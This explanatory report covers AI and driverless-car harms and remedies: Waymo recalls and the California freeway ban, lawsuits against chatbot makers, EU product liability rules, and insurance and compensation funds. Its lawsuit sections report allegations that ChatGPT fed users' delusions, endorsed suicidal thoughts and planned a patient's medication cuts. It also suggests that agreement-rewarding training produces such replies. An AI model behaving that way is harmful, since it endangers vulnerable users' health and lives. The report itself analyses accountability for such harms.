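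None of the restrictions removed pictures that people had already saved, and they came too late to protect some children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reported that users of a dark web forum had boasted about criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that they had apparently made with Grok.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

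The United States has a much fuller system for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash.

| What happened in the crash | Report due |
|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, an air bag deployed or a vehicle towed away | Within five days of the company receiving notice |
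| Only property damage, likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the following month |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, but the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |

A company has notice of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. This is stricter than California's rule for AI developers. A crash is also reportable if the driverless car touched nothing but contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly. The penalty for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

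NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with personal details and some business information removed. It expects about 5,400 reports a year from driverless systems. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the current rules for now and said it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### How a software recall works

NHTSA can learn of possible defects from crash reports, complaints, police reports and the news, and it can open an investigation and demand more data. In May 2024 it began examining reports that Waymo's cars had behaved unexpectedly, including by hitting gates and chains. Waymo changed the software that November, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* records the recall that followed in 2025.

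The manufacturer normally decides whether to issue a recall. If it concludes that its product has a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA and repair the defect. If it refuses, NHTSA can order it to. The manufacturer's report describes the fault and the remedy, and gives the number of vehicles and the dates on which it learned of the problem.

Waymo's school-bus recall followed these steps:

1. The faulty software reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. On 22 September Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case.
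2. In October engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common, found the cause and wrote a repair.
3. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release the repair outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.
4. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board looked at the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

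The recall therefore came after the repair. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no owners to notify or garage appointments to arrange. The recall added a public, dated account that others could compare with events on the road. That mattered because a school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed 19 violations and said some had happened after Waymo assured it that a fix was in place. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the district's account of a car that passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road".

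The fault caused no collisions, but repairing every car took eight weeks from the first known case. Going back to the software from before August would perhaps have been faster, but it would also have undone any other improvements made since then.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's average safety record is very good. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271 million miles, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026; Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). That works out at roughly 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

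The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, over about 50 million miles. The comparison has weaknesses. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones, and CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports a less favourable result in one city. Still, two analyses with different methods found large reductions, and only a large error would reverse them.

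A system that performs well on average can still have a serious fault, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

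Waymo's response this time looked exemplary. It restricted freeway driving the next day, decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. The software recognised roadworks better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when roadworks might be nearby. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 cars had the update.

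But eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate case, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the incidents had recurred despite the corrections made after 18 May. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

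Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the roadworks incident the department cited (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, the second such halt of the year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

Within days, Waymo filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already repaired when it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no repair for that fault as of 30 November, so the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

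Starting with a restriction is reasonable when the cause is unclear, and Waymo had done it before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. By that date, every affected car had new maps and stricter limits on driving in bad weather. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the resulting recall but required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a permanent remedy. A temporary limit is less likely to lapse unnoticed if the regulator keeps asking for the permanent remedy.

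The freeway ban is compatible with the average safety record, because eleven incidents without a collision don't add to a count of injury crashes. A car travelling at speed through roadworks could still kill several people at once. The workers there did not choose to ride in a driverless taxi, and lower risks for other road users do not make up for the danger to them. California's response suited the problem because it stopped the dangerous use and let the rest of the service continue.

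### Why cars are easier to correct than chatbots

Car crashes are easy to count because they usually leave damage, witnesses and an insurance claim, but a chatbot can recommend a wrong dose without anyone noticing. Miles driven are also an obvious measure of exposure for cars, while a chatbot company first has to decide which questions to count.

Officials can also take targeted action on cars. NHTSA can order a recall, and California can change a single condition of a company's permit. No American regulator has a comparable general power over chatbots. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the governments that objected to Grok in January mostly had to threaten action against the whole service to get one feature changed. Installing a fix, however, is no harder for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers than for a car.

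The system for cars still has serious gaps. The federal crash reports don't include mileage, so NHTSA cannot calculate crash rates from them alone. NHTSA says the reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to grade companies, and it declined to require mileage because of the extra work for them. It can request mileage during an investigation, but everyone else depends largely on what the companies choose to publish.

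NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses. Because Waymo's cars hit nothing in the eleven closed-lane incidents, the federal crash-reporting order would not have covered any of them. Reports of every sudden swerve would overwhelm the agency, but it could require reports of a few specific events that can shortly precede a fatal crash, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus.

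The federal recall process is weakest at checking repairs. It did not require Waymo to prove to an outsider that the June software worked before the cars returned to the freeways. The faults in the autumn may have differed from those in the spring, and nobody outside Waymo can say whether the June repair reduced the failure rate, because that depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. Between 1 October and 9 November, the rate would be about one in 900 if they handled 10,000 closures correctly, but one in ten if they handled 100.

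California has now put the burden of proof on Waymo. It could set a specific test by requiring the cars to encounter 1,000 real or staged lane closures, with a safety driver on board, and enter none of them. By the rule of three, passing would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With thousands of cars on the road, the state might reasonably ask for a stricter test.

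## Compensating people who were harmed

Even a perfect repair to the pharmacy's chatbot would leave the girl's family with her hospital bills and perhaps years of follow-up care. In most American states, they could try to recover these costs through two main types of legal claim, negligence and product liability.

To prove negligence, the family must show that the pharmacy owed the girl a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. Under strict product liability, they must show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) lists claims over faulty design, manufacturing errors, and missing or ineffective warnings. Design and warnings matter most for a chatbot because every customer gets the same one.

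Courts judge a design partly by what an ordinary customer would expect. The family of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025, argues that ChatGPT falls short of that standard, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Many courts also ask whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. A strong example of such a design would be a chatbot that asks whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms before giving a dose.

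### Proving the cause

Blood tests can link liver damage to too much paracetamol, and a saved chat can show whether a chatbot suggested the dose. The cause is harder to prove after a suicide or sudden death, which usually has several possible causes. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned how she would reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). But people with severe epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even when they take their medicine, so OpenAI could argue that she might have died anyway.

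A civil court normally asks whether the product more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of a certain kind of death from 20 to 30 per million users. It causes 10 of the 30 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. On those statistics alone, all 30 families would lose. If the rate rose from 20 to 60 instead, the chance would be two-thirds and all 60 families could win, including the 20 whose relatives would have died anyway. Families therefore need evidence about the person who died, such as messages sent shortly before the death.

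American plaintiffs can demand chat logs, test results and internal emails from a company, but often only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case. An early ruling that lets a case proceed can therefore give plaintiffs access to evidence, even when it doesn't decide whether the company was at fault.

A later repair can also be evidence that a safer design was possible. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because allowing this might lead companies to delay repairs. California's courts allow it in strict liability cases, so a developer that expects lawsuits there has some reason to hesitate before fixing a fault, though leaving the fault in place would usually cost more.

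### Developer, deployer or agent

The pharmacy can blame the developer for a model that confuses units, and the developer can blame the pharmacy for not checking the doses. The family may have to sue both because it cannot know which is right before it sees their records.

AI agents make it harder to compensate people who were harmed. Techdirt's *Negligence stories* describes an August 2026 ruling by a federal appeals court that, under the US hacking law, a person "accesses" a computer, not the AI agent. The court must still decide which person that is: the user who set the task, the business that supplied the agent, or the developer that trained it.

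### Product, service or speech

Strict product liability applies only to products. AI companies have argued that a chatbot is a service, or that its answers are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

A federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after using the app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the order. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

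This distinction works well for the pharmacy software, because confusing pounds with kilograms is plainly a fault in how it works. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages despair. The harmful words express an idea, but training that rewards agreement may have made the chatbot likely to produce them.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a law that protects websites from claims over other people's content. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because a chatbot writes its own answers.

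National Law Review also suggests that the usual test for a defective design may not suit opaque models, because even their developers cannot say exactly why a model gave a particular answer. But a family shouldn't need to explain how the model works internally if it can show that a simple safeguard would have prevented the injury.

### Settlements and early rulings

Garcia's case never reached a verdict because she settled on 7 January 2026 with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. According to ABC17 News, the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked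 to teen suicide*, 2026).

A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but it ends the case without a finding of fault. Because this case settled, the 2025 ruling remains one trial judge's view, which other courts are free to reject.

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. In February 2026 a court there coordinated twelve of them under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says the claims arise from GPT-4o. Coordination puts the pretrial work before one court, which saves money and reduces the risk of contradictory rulings, but it doesn't mean that the court believes the claims.

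*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

Other cases have also produced arguments and procedural rulings:

- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April a federal judge let the suit continue although the family had also sued in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).
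- Three suits concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases it also said that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).
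- The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI. In July a judge refused to end the case (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)).

No judge found in these rulings that a chatbot caused a death or that its maker was at fault. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

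### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after an investigation that had widened to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court without ruling on whether the state's claims were right (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

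On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

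OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate it. The later product cannot excuse earlier false claims, but it is relevant to what a court should order now. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections don't work as intended.

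These suits avoid part of the problem of proving cause. A state that claims OpenAI misled consumers can focus on what the company said and knew, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But civil penalties normally go to the state, so a victory might change the product without compensating the people who were harmed. The sums can be large, as in August, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media.

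On 28 September, Florida requested the most drastic remedy, a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida quoted OpenAI's leaders' own support for limits in its motion, writing that they "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

Courts usually grant such an order only if the plaintiff is likely to win and money could not make up for harm done before the case is decided. The second condition is easy to argue when children may die. The request about new models is much harder to justify, because a county judge hearing a consumer-protection case would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail for a company that operates worldwide. An order about minors or advertising would fit the claims better.

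### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The pharmacy sells the chatbot under its own name, so it would count as the manufacturer. The developer could be liable too, because its model is a component. If both are liable for the same injury, the family can collect the full amount from either, and the companies can dispute their shares afterwards.

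A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the claimant proves a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. Liver damage after an excessive dose of paracetamol fits this rule well, but a suicide after months of conversation may not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

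The directive also makes a manufacturer responsible after release for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, as long as the product stays under its control. The manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. But while the product is still under its control, it can't rely only on what was known at launch. A developer that learns of a fault after release therefore has a strong reason to correct it.

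The new rules have two important gaps. They cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not financial loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive also excludes information itself. In 2021 the EU's top court held, under the old rules, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot company compared a wrong dose to that misprint, the family would have the better argument, because the chatbot's software produced the error.

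Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's new law expressly covers software and AI, and can make manufacturers liable for harm from missing security updates (Hesse (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend mainly on national law.

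### Losses that damages cannot cover

Winning a case does not guarantee payment. If a fault injures 5,000 people at an average cost of $500,000 each, the total is $2.5 billion, and a company with $100 million could pay only 4% of that. The old EU rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects at €70 million or more. The new directive removes that option, but compensation still depends on how much the company can pay.

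People with small losses seldom sue. In Europe, the directive would not help those who lost only money, for example by following a chatbot's bad tax advice.

Damages for a death go to the survivors and often cover little more than lost income, funeral costs and lost companionship. US transport officials value preventing one death at more than $13 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would prevent ten deaths, and courts award $2 million for each. Even if every family sued and won, the developer would pay $20 million in damages, so it would save $30 million by leaving out a safeguard worth over $130 million to the public.

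### Punitive damages, insurance and funds

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, addresses the largest harms in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court could make a developer pay for human extinction, and no insurer could cover it. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases where a system has caused a smaller harm and came with a risk of an uninsurable one. He would not require proof of malice or recklessness. In a simplified form:

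punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm / chance of a smaller case that leads to an award

Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. If it has a 5% chance of instead causing a smaller accident for which a court can hold the developer liable, the punitive award for that accident should be $200 million. Before release, the developer then expects to pay 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, which equals the expected loss.

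The main objection is that nobody can estimate the first probability well. At one in 100,000 the award would be $2 billion, and at one in 100 million it would be $2 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $200 million on top of a $1 million injury is 200 times. Courts may consider harm that could have happened, which supports Weil's proposal somewhat, but a one-in-a-million catastrophe would stretch that principle. His proposal still improves on ordinary damages, which don't account for the catastrophic risk.

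Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, is a more familiar remedy. A state could require every company offering medical chatbots to carry $50 million of cover, as it requires drivers to insure their cars. People harmed by a small company would then be more likely to be paid, and the insurer could charge less if the company checked doses automatically. But insurers have few past AI losses to base prices on. If they charge every company the same, careless companies pay too little for the risk they create. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI, and in July Claims Journal published a report on growing interest in excluding it from policies. Compulsory cover therefore suits frequent, measurable injuries much better than catastrophes.

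A compensation fund can pay people who cannot identify or successfully sue a responsible company. The US vaccine injury programme, for example, collects a tax on each dose and pays for listed injuries without proof of fault. American nuclear plants carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, all reactor owners contribute to a shared pool. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion.

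The main objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to be careful, because responsible developers help to pay for careless ones. Charging companies with worse records more would reduce this problem, but that requires comparable measurements of harm, which developers don't yet produce. A fund could also pay the girl's family promptly and then sue the pharmacy or the developer to recover the money.
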